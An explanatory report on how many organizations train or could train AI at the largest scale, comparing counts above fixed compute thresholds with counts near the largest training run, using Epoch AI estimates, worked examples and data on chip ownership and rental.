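# How many organizations can train AI at the largest scale, and how many pass fixed compute thresholds

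## Training compute and the largest run

A large AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a set of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random, which makes the model useless until the developer trains it. A training run is a long calculation that repeatedly takes in examples, measures the error in the model's output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The biggest runs use tens of thousands of specialized chips for months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and few organizations have done one. The exact number depends on which runs count as the biggest, and most definitions start with the amount of arithmetic in the run.

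A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Our World in Data, a publisher of research data, defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Someone doing one sum a second would need more than thirty years to reach a billion (10^9), and the models relevant to this report took 10^23 FLOP or more. Each step up in the exponent is an order of magnitude, or ten times as much, so 10^26 FLOP is a thousand times 10^23.

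### From chips to FLOP

Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, and the step from speed to total is a multiplication. Most public figures on the subject come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models and the hardware behind them. The formula in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* is:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilization

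A chip's peak speed, listed on the manufacturer's datasheet, assumes the chip is never idle. In training, chips are idle much of the time because they wait for data from memory or results from other chips, or because the work can't be divided evenly. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50% for large runs spread over many chips, according to *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's model database.

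That documentation uses one version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, as an example. OpenAI reported training it for roughly 2,500 "V100-days", the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes a hypothetical cluster of about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that most developers train on) with a combined peak of 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second. The same calculation gives about 5 × 10^28 FLOP for 100 days at 30% utilization. The number of chips alone is a poor guide to the size of a run, because a hundred thousand chips do three times as much arithmetic in three months as in one, and a newer generation of chip can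 do several times the work of an older one in the same period.

### Pre-training and post-training

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, they train it to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text, often along with images and computer code. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably behave as intended. In post-training, they train the base model further on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good result.

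Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers found the techniques behind "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, and extra post-training became worthwhile. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these techniques can cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train performs as well as one that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

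Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, defines training compute as the compute used for pre-training and fine-tuning. This excludes the experiments that come before the final run, which together use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments and final runs, at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, far more than the cost of any single run.

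Several released models can also share one base. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, both from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as one model because R1 is V3 with more post-training. When a developer uses a big model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the big model's compute belongs in the small model's total. Epoch AI raised that question in its GPT-5 article and left it open.

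### Why analysts count compute

Most people care about what a model can do, but analysts and lawmakers track the compute used to train it, partly because it can be measured or estimated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's new flagship model, gives dozens of test scores and no figure for training compute, which is normal for the industry. Still, a run on this scale is hard to hide because it needs chips, buildings and electricity. Outsiders can often estimate the total from partial information about these, though the accuracy varies.

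Compute also has the advantage of being known before the finished model can be tested, because a developer has to reserve the chips and plan the length of a run before it begins. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while Meta was still training it.

The remaining reason is that compute has tracked capability, closely enough that Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests when the developer has disclosed nothing. The relationship is still loose. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

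The link between training compute and capability has become looser since 2024. GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI found that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the very largest runs had grown much faster. The organization with the largest run therefore doesn't necessarily have the best model, and a count of organizations near the top by compute only shows how many have trained a model at that scale.

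### How the largest run has grown

The largest run is the one with the most compute, known or estimated, at a given date, and its size is the compute frontier. The frontier has risen very fast. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identifies two Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017 as the first models above 10^23 FLOP. Language models, including GPT-3, reached that scale in 2020. GPT-4 was the first model at 10^25, in March 2023, and Grok-3 was the first in Epoch AI's data above 10^26, in February 2025. The paper had forecast that a model would cross 10^26 in 2024 if growth continued at four times a year, which was a little early.

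The table lists some of the best-known runs that were the largest, or close to it, when they were trained. Every figure outside the last row is an estimate or a lower bound.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Who estimated it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | above 10^23 | Rahman and colleagues, April 2024 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 |
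| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26, later about 3 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, mid-2025; revised by June 2026 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, later about 4 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, mid-2025; revised by June 2026 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, 2025; unchanged in September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | none published | |

The revised figures deserve some caution because they come from a copy of Epoch AI's database on a data-center website, *Power & grid demand*. If the copy is accurate, Epoch AI raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 about sixfold and lowered its estimate for Grok-3 by about a third, reversing their order. GPT-4's figure is based on secondhand reports of the chips used and the training time. Epoch AI based its estimates for Grok 4 on what it knew of Grok-3 and on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". It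 estimated that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

Individual estimates may be off by a good deal, but the trend through them is steadier. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months and grows tenfold about every 17 months. Over the whole period, the compute of the top five models has risen roughly 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's earlier studies found similar rates, about 4 times a year in 2022 and 4 to 5 in the 2024 follow-up. These rates describe groups of leading models, so the compute of the largest run alone can grow faster or slower. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the top estimate rose about 24-fold in 28 months,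 a little under 4 times a year.

Developers achieved this growth by using more chips, running them for longer and buying better ones. The number of chips has probably mattered most since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The biggest clusters now hold more than 100,000 chips (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). Training runs can get only somewhat longer, since GPT-4's already took 90 to 100 days, according to an estimate used in Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025).

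Grok 4 may no longer hold the record. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026, but that month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said its training run was OpenAI's largest yet, using more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, the same type as in Epoch AI's hypothetical cluster of 3.7 million.

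That allows a rough guess. Epoch AI's figures for the imagined cluster imply about 5.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each GPU. If OpenAI ran 100,000 of them for 100 days at 30% utilization, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times Grok 4. But that speed is for 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers the same chips run about half as fast, and the total drops to around 7 × 10^26 FLOP, not far above Grok 4. OpenAI has published neither the length of the run nor the number format, and the true figure could lie outside this range. For comparison, if the largest run had grown 5 times a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026.

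The hardware for a bigger run exists. Colossus 2, the largest data center on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If one training run could use all of that capacity, it would match Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours in about a week.

The European Union's AI Act sets a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 United States executive order set one of 10^26. GPT-4 had already passed the EU's threshold when the Act became law. These thresholds are fixed, while the compute used in the largest training run grows several-fold every year. The number of organizations that train AI at the largest scale therefore depends on whether "largest scale" means passing a fixed threshold or coming close to the largest run at the time.

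## The two counts and why they move apart

Both counts are based on X_i(t), the compute used in the largest training run that developer i has finished by date t. A developer is an organization that trains its own model from scratch, so an organization that only adapts someone else's model doesn't count. The compute frontier, F(t), is the largest X_i(t) across all developers.

The fixed count uses a threshold T that never changes, such as 10^25 FLOP:

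fixed count at date t = number of developers with X_i(t) ≥ T

The frontier count uses a relative threshold, which is the largest run divided by some factor r, usually ten:

frontier count at date t = number of developers with X_i(t) ≥ F(t) / r

If the largest run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and r is ten, the relative threshold is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The next record run will raise that threshold, while T will stay the same.

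The fixed count can never fall, because a developer's largest run so far can't shrink. The startup Inflection AI reported using 10^25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 model, so it stays in the count at 10^25 even if it never trains anything again. The frontier count can rise or fall. With r = 10, a developer whose largest run used exactly 10^25 FLOP dropped out of that count as soon as another developer used more than 10^26 on a run.

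The two counts are equal when F = r × T, because the relative and fixed thresholds are then the same. When the largest run is smaller than that, the relative threshold is lower, so the frontier count is at least as high as the fixed count, and when the run is larger, the reverse is true. With a fixed threshold of 10^25 and a factor of ten, the switch came when Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February 2025. With a fixed threshold of 10^26, it comes at 10^27. Grok 4 used only half that much compute, and the rough range for GPT-6 Astra, 7 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27, includes 10^27.

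A fixed threshold therefore falls behind the frontier as training compute grows. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute in AI regulation, describes the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order as above the frontier at the time. Under the paper's interpretation, the EU's AI Act is aimed at models at or above the frontier, and its 10^25 threshold would need updating to stay there.

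### A worked example

Suppose developer A has done the largest training run, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's. Developer B's largest run is half that size, C's is a quarter, D's is an eighth, and so on through many smaller developers. The compute in A's largest run grows fivefold each year, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier language models since 2020. The fixed threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the frontier count includes every developer whose largest run is within a factor of ten of the largest overall.

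In year 0 the fixed count is two, including B, which is exactly at the fixed threshold. The relative threshold is 2 × 10^24. D is above it at 2.5 × 10^24 and the next developer is below it at 1.25 × 10^24, so the frontier count is four.

Now suppose every follower's compute also grows 5 times a year. After one year A is at 10^26, B at 5 × 10^25, C at 2.5 × 10^25 and D at 1.25 × 10^25, so four developers are above 10^25. There are six after two years and eight after three, when the ninth developer is at 9.8 × 10^24, about 2% below the threshold. The frontier count doesn't change, because everybody's compute has grown by the same factor. D is still at an eighth of A's level, and the developer behind D is still at a sixteenth.

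If the followers grow only threefold a year, then after three years A is at 2.5 × 10^27 and B is at 2.7 × 10^26, just within a factor of ten of A. C, at 1.35 × 10^26, is well outside that range. The fixed count has still risen to six.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Relative threshold (FLOP) | Fixed count, followers grow 5x | Frontier count, followers grow 5x | Fixed count, followers grow 3x | Frontier count, followers grow 3x |
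|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 11 | 4 | 8 | 1 |

With the slower followers, the number of developers above 10^25 triples in three years while the number near the frontier halves. A year later, A is the only developer near the frontier, and eight developers have passed 10^25. Both counts are correct and cover the same companies over the same years, but someone who reported only the fixed count would describe a field that is opening up, while someone who reported only the frontier count would describe one that is closing.

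Real developers are not spaced this regularly, and their number is limited. If only six organizations ever trained large models, the fixed count would stop rising at six. The spacing also affects how smoothly the counts change, because a cluster of developers just below a threshold can make either count jump.

### The gap as a delay

A distance in compute is also a distance in time. Suppose the largest run grows by a factor g every year, so that F(t) = F(0) × g^t. A developer whose largest run is F(t)/r today stands where the frontier stood L years ago. Over those L years the frontier grew by a factor of g^L, and that factor has to equal r. Taking logarithms of both sides:

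L = ln(r) / ln(g)

For a factor of ten and growth of 5 times a year, L is 2.303 / 1.609, or 1.43 years. At that pace, being within a factor of ten of the largest run means being no more than about 17 months behind the leader. The table gives L in months for other widths and growth rates.

| Width r | Growth 3x a year | 4x | 5x | 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
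| 10 | 25 | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 34 | 31 |

Epoch AI's 90% range for compute growth is 4 to 6 times a year, so a factor of ten could represent 15 to 20 months. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but the compute used in record runs rises in jumps.

The fixed count also gives developers more time to catch up as the threshold ages. The follower lag at a given scale is the time between the first developer's run at that scale and a later developer's first run there. The fixed count includes the developers whose lag at T is no longer than the time since somebody first reached T. GPT-4 reached 10^25 in March 2023, so in December 2026 the count can include developers that got there up to 45 months later. This allowance grows by a month every month, while the allowance in the frontier count stays at about 17 months as long as the largest run keeps growing 5 times a year.

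The two counts move apart even if no developer catches up with another. If each follower stays the same length of time behind the leader, the frontier count stays constant, while the number of developers past a fixed compute threshold keeps rising until the slowest one has passed it.

In the worked example with slower followers, the lag gets 8 months longer with every order of magnitude. If A had been growing fivefold a year before year 0, B reached 10^25 about 5 months after A. It reaches 10^26 about 13 months after A, and 10^27 about 21 months after. B falls out of the frontier count soon after the lag exceeds 17 months. Real followers' lags can only be estimated from the record of actual runs and their dates.

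L measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower needs to catch up. Reaching the leader's current level takes the follower ln(r)/ln(h), where h is the follower's own growth rate. A developer that is ten times behind and growing threefold a year needs 25 months to match today's largest run. By then, a leader growing fivefold a year will have grown another 29-fold.

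### When the frontier count rises, holds or falls

Each year a follower's distance from the leader, expressed as a fraction of the largest run, changes by a factor of h/g. This gives a simple rule when followers share one growth rate:

- If h is less than g, the fractions shrink and the frontier count falls, eventually to one.
- If h equals g, the frontier count holds.
- If h is greater than g, the frontier count rises, until a follower overtakes the leader.

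The fixed count rises in all these cases, as long as h is above 1 and some developers are still below the threshold. Once the leader has passed T, its growth rate does not affect the count.

The frontier count falls faster when the ratio between the growth rates is higher and when developers start further behind the largest run. A developer that starts at 1/a of the largest run drops out after ln(r/a) / ln(g/h) years. With growth rates of 5 and 3 and a width of ten, D drops out after 5 months, C after 1.8 years and B after 3.2 years.

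The frontier count can't keep rising in the same way indefinitely. Suppose the followers in the example grew 8-fold a year while A still grew 5-fold. After one year, the developer at a sixteenth of A's level would reach a tenth, and the frontier count would rise from four to five. After about a year and a half, B would overtake A and become the leader, and the other followers would then be growing no faster than the leader. About five years later, A would fall below a tenth of B's level, and the count would return to four. For the count to keep rising, smaller developers must keep growing faster than whoever leads at the time, so developers' compute levels must move closer together.

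Epoch AI found growth rates close to the example's 3 and 5 when it compared language models from China with those from everywhere else, using its database as it stood in January 2025. Among the top ten models by compute in each group at each date, compute had grown 2.9 times a year in China and 4.8 times a year elsewhere since late 2021. If these rates applied to single companies, a Chinese developer at half the size of the largest run would leave the frontier count after a little over three years. When Epoch AI looked only at the largest model in each group, the rates were 3.1 and 4.2, and the same developer would stay in the count for more than five years. A modest change in the measure of growth can thus move the exit date by two years. These rates are also averages over groups of companies, and a single company may depart from its group's trend at any time.

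Developers also don't grow smoothly. A company typically trains a very large model, then spends months on other things before it trains a bigger one. In the version of the example where everyone grows fivefold a year, suppose A finishes its new run a few months before the others. A is now at 10^26, while B, C and D are still at 10^25, 5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^24. Only A and B are within a factor of ten, so the frontier count drops from four to two. A few months later the others finish their own runs, and the count returns to four, with the developers' relative sizes the same as before. An analyst who counts just after a record run will get a lower number than one who counts just before the next, so a single low count is weak evidence of concentration.

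### If the largest run stops growing

When the largest run stops growing, the relative threshold stops rising too, and the frontier count becomes a fixed count with a higher threshold. It can no longer fall, and it rises whenever another developer passes that threshold.

In the example with slower followers, suppose A stops after year 3 at 2.5 × 10^27. The relative threshold then stays at 2.5 × 10^26. The frontier count rises from two to three in year 4 and five in year 5, whereas it would have been one in both years if A had kept going. The fixed count is eight in year 4 and nine in year 5 whether A stops or not. Just after year 5, B overtakes A, and the largest run starts growing again at B's rate of 3 times a year. So if only the leader stops, the largest run stops growing only until the nearest follower catches up. If a shortage of chips or power stopped everyone at once, neither count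 would change.

Growth in training compute is more likely to slow than to hold steady or stop. Epoch AI found that the time spent training frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on the current trend developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. After that, unless developers make up the difference with more chips, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, which is the overall rate of 5 divided by 1.4. A tenfold increase would then take 22 months instead of 17, so a developer 20 months behind would return to the frontier count without having sped up.

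The largest run may also appear to stop growing only because companies haven't disclosed larger ones. On Epoch AI's list, Grok 4 was still the largest known run fourteen months after its release. If the largest run had really stayed the same size for that long, followers tripling their compute each year would have narrowed the gap by a factor of 3.6. But GPT-6 Astra may be bigger, and other companies may have done large runs they haven't described. When the true largest run is bigger than the largest known one, the relative threshold is too low and the frontier count is too high.

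### Choices that change the answer

Many published figures that look like counts of developers are counts of models. Epoch AI projects the number of models "near the frontier", which it defines as more than 10% of the largest run so far. This is the same factor-of-ten range, applied to models instead of developers. Epoch AI leaves the number of developers to future work. The two counts differ widely because the leading companies release so many models. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19.

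Counting models also requires a rule about variants. Epoch AI counts models with a shared base as one, and where a family includes many sizes or checkpoints, it generally picks the version that used the most compute. A count of developers mostly avoids this problem, because another variant of a model doesn't change whether the company's largest run has passed 10^25.

The definitions above count every organization that has ever passed a threshold. One can also count only those that passed it with a run this year, and that number can fall. Comparing a running total with a yearly count is misleading. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the running total of notable models above 10^26 FLOP goes from 10 by 2026 to 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030, while the number near the frontier, 11 in 2030, covers a single year. Between 2028 and 2030 the total rises by about 78 models a year, so the yearly ratio is about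 7 to 1, compared with 21 to 1 if 235 is divided by 11. The gap is still wide, but two-thirds of the apparent difference came from mixing the two kinds of count.

The same projections show how the two counts diverge. Epoch AI tested how much its forecast for 10^26 depends on each assumption. At first, the assumed number of models near the largest run matters a great deal, because only models near the frontier can pass 10^26. By 2030 it hardly matters, because the frontier is far beyond 10^26 and most models above that threshold are far below the frontier.

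Setting the width r to 10 is a convention. In year 0 of the worked example, the frontier count is two for a width of 2 or 3, four for a width of 10, and seven for a width of 100. A narrow width is closer to the ordinary meaning of "at the frontier", but the data don't support it well. Even the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of 3, so for many pairs of models, nobody outside the companies can tell whether one is within a factor of 2 of the other.

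**The largest run so far or the largest this year.** The two are the same in any year that sets a record. They differ when a record stands, and a single unusual run can then distort the count for years. DeepMind's two Go-playing systems passed 10^23 FLOP three years before any language model, but most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Epoch AI treats them as outliers in its study of compute growth because including them lowers the growth rate it finds since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. In a frontier count based on the largest run so far, they would raise the threshold for every later developer until someone broke the record.

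The frontier count is more sensitive to estimation errors than the fixed count. An error in one developer's compute estimate can change only that developer's status under a fixed threshold, but an error in the estimate for the largest run moves the relative threshold and may change the status of several developers at once. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is just within a factor of ten of the largest run if that run is Grok 4. It falls outside if the largest run is GPT-6 Astra and Astra is close to the size its chip count suggests.

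### Why a top ten can't measure concentration

The best-known definition of a frontier model, from Epoch AI, is based on rank rather than a fixed or relative threshold. A model qualifies if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. Epoch AI's public data page gave the number as five in January 2025 and as ten by September, but one of its table pages still used five in October 2026. The changelog records only that Epoch AI "clarified" the criterion in May 2025, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

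The definition works well for Epoch AI's purpose of measuring how fast compute grows at the top. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI tried every list length from 5 to 20 models and got growth rates between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year for 2010 to 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis of what drives the growth found no significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15. A ranking is also less sensitive to outliers than a threshold tied to the record, because one giant run pushes only one model off the list but can push any number of developers below the threshold.

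A top-ten list can't measure concentration, because it always contains ten models. In the worked example, if each developer has one model, the tenth developer is at 1/512 of A's level in year 0. Three years later, it is still at 1/512 if all developers grow at the same rate, but at about 1/2,400 if the followers grow more slowly. In the slower case the frontier count halves, while the top ten still has ten members.

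The number of models added to the list each year mostly reflects how often developers release models and how fast those models grow. One company that trained ten record-breaking models in a year would add the same number as ten companies that trained one each.

Epoch AI's older definition has a milder form of the same problem. In 2022, Epoch counted a model as large-scale if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time, on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about 22% of models meet that test however far the largest run is ahead of the rest, so the number that qualify depends mainly on how many models researchers publish.

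A ranked list still gives some information about concentration. The ratio between the first and tenth entries shows how spread out the field is, and the number of different companies among the ten gives some indication of how many are involved. But that number can't go above ten, and it would be ten in both versions of the example.

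## Having trained a large model and being able to train one

Both counts include only developers that have finished a run. A company with 50,000 idle chips and a good research team may appear in neither, though it could pass 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The capacity count includes such companies because it covers every organization that has, or could rent, enough chips for a run of a given size, whether or not it has done one. The total depends partly on how many chips a run needs, but more on how "could" is defined.

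### How many chips a run needs

The formula for training compute can also be used to estimate how many chips a run needs. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. If a run achieves 40% of that, each chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 2,900 H100s, a run of 10^26 takes about 29,000, and a run of 10^27 takes about 290,000.

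These numbers vary a good deal with the length of the run and the share of peak speed the chips reach. The table gives the number of H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as many, and one of 10^27 FLOP needs ten times as many.

| Length of run | 30% of peak | 40% of peak | 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 129,000 | 96,000 | 77,000 |
| 100 days | 39,000 | 29,000 | 23,000 |
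| 180 days | 21,000 | 16,000 | 13,000 |
| 270 days | 14,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |

The largest and smallest entries differ by a factor of 15, which is more than the gap between one threshold and the next. An organization with 11,000 chips can reach 10^26 if it trains for nine months.

Two real runs suggest that 40% for 100 days is a fair middle case. Grok 4's estimated 246 million chip-hours imply 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H100, about 1.4 times the assumed rate. At that speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need around 205,000 chips for 100 days. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that it would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. GPT-4 was trained for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, according to leaked data. Josh You rates the H100 at about three times the A100, which makes those chips equivalent to about 8,300 H100s.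 Under the 40% assumption, they would have done about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 30% more than Epoch AI's estimate for the model.

Most organizations own a mixture of chips, so analysts convert their holdings to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI bases this conversion on each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers (Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership). An H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second (*Epoch AI's AI Chip Users Documentation (2026)*), about twice its 16-bit speed. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit at 40% of peak would need about 146,000 H100s for 10^27 FLOP, so the 290,000 figure is cautious.

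### Who holds the chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips worth roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Installation takes weeks or months, so only between 12 and 16 million were operating. Sixteen million, used for nothing else, would have been enough for about 55 training runs of 10^27 FLOP at the same time.

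A few American companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI also estimates that the five "hyperscalers" (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), which run the largest fleets of data centers, held 71% of the total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

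Smaller owners also hold a lot of chips by the standard of a training run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data estimates that CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, has about 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation and xAI has about 550,000. The xAI figure is between a seventh and a quarter of the Nvidia capacity that each of the four biggest hyperscalers owns, so each of those four had between 2 and 4 million H100-equivalents in Nvidia chips alone. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Oracle bought just over 500,000 in the first nine months of 2025.

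Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains models, since OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much capacity each of five leading developers uses for research, training and serving customers. The table lists xAI as SpaceXAI, the name it took after SpaceX bought it. Tesla disclosed its own figure, and the figure for Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, is from Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). The last column applies the 40% and 100-day assumptions to the whole fleet.

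| Organization | Owns or uses | H100-equivalents | Date | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | owns | about 5,000,000 | end of 2025 | 1.7 × 10^28 |
| OpenAI | uses | 1,743,000 | end of 2025 | 6.0 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | uses | 1,583,000 | end of 2025 | 5.5 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | uses | 1,190,000 | end of 2025 | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | uses | 996,000 | end of 2025 | 3.4 × 10^27 |
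| CoreWeave | owns | 781,000 | end of 2025 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | uses | 615,000 | end of 2025 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Tesla | owns | 120,000 | September 2025 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| Voltage Park | owns | 24,000 | 2026 | 8.3 × 10^25 |

Some of the estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's 90% range is 1.0 to 2.5 million because Epoch AI can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. But even the lowest bound for any of the five developers, SpaceXAI's 551,000, is nearly twice what a run of 10^27 needs.

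All five passed that level comfortably only because their fleets had grown so quickly. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used three-quarters of its capacity for 100 days. Anthropic had about 209,000 and would have needed all of them for four and a half months. You estimated that OpenAI's fleet was somewhat larger at the start of 2025, around 500,000 GPUs, and said that tying up half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". A year later, the same run would have taken a sixth of OpenAI's capacity and a quarter of Anthropic's.

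### Hard cases

CoreWeave has enough chips for two runs of 10^27, but its business is renting them to other companies. Oracle also mainly rents out its AI chips, and OpenAI uses the largest site Oracle has built for this, in Abilene, Texas. An analyst who lists both Oracle and OpenAI counts the same chips twice. This is legitimate in a count of capacity, because either company could in principle use those chips for a run, but it means the organizations counted couldn't all do their runs at once.

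OpenAI and Anthropic are the opposite case. They have done some of the world's largest runs on other companies' hardware, so any useful definition of "able" has to include renting. Rented capacity can also change hands quickly. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent chips from another developer, xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal covers all of the Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, which is enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP.

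If we count organizations that could rent chips, money and chip supply set the limit. At $2 an hour for each H100, the rate Epoch AI uses to check its CoreWeave estimate, the chips cost about $14 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $140 million for 10^26. Thousands of companies could afford the smaller sum. Finding the 29,000 chips that the larger run would need for 100 days is harder. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and thinks the most likely cause is buying by OpenAI and Anthropic.

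Companies already use many of their chips to run products. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and running its products. If SpaceXAI did the same, it would have about 308,000 H100-equivalents for research. That is just enough for one training run of 10^27 operations, with nothing left for the experiments and other work that took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The other laboratories' parent companies also need chips for their other businesses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates for Meta in mid-2025 put the share used to choose posts and advertisements at about half.

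A company whose chips are in use by customers could still do a large run if it took the chips back for three months and accepted the lost revenue. The capacity count therefore includes such companies, although a run would be very expensive for some of them, such as SpaceXAI.

Chips in different places are harder to use together. Epoch AI's list of individual data centers, last updated in June 2026, has seven sites with at least 290,000 H100-equivalents in operation: Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses; Meta's Prometheus; Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin; Colossus 2; Abilene; and a Google site in Pryor, Oklahoma. Colossus 1 is slightly below that, at about 280,000. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that owners often divide a site among several users and tasks, so even a site that is big enough may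 not be available for a single run.

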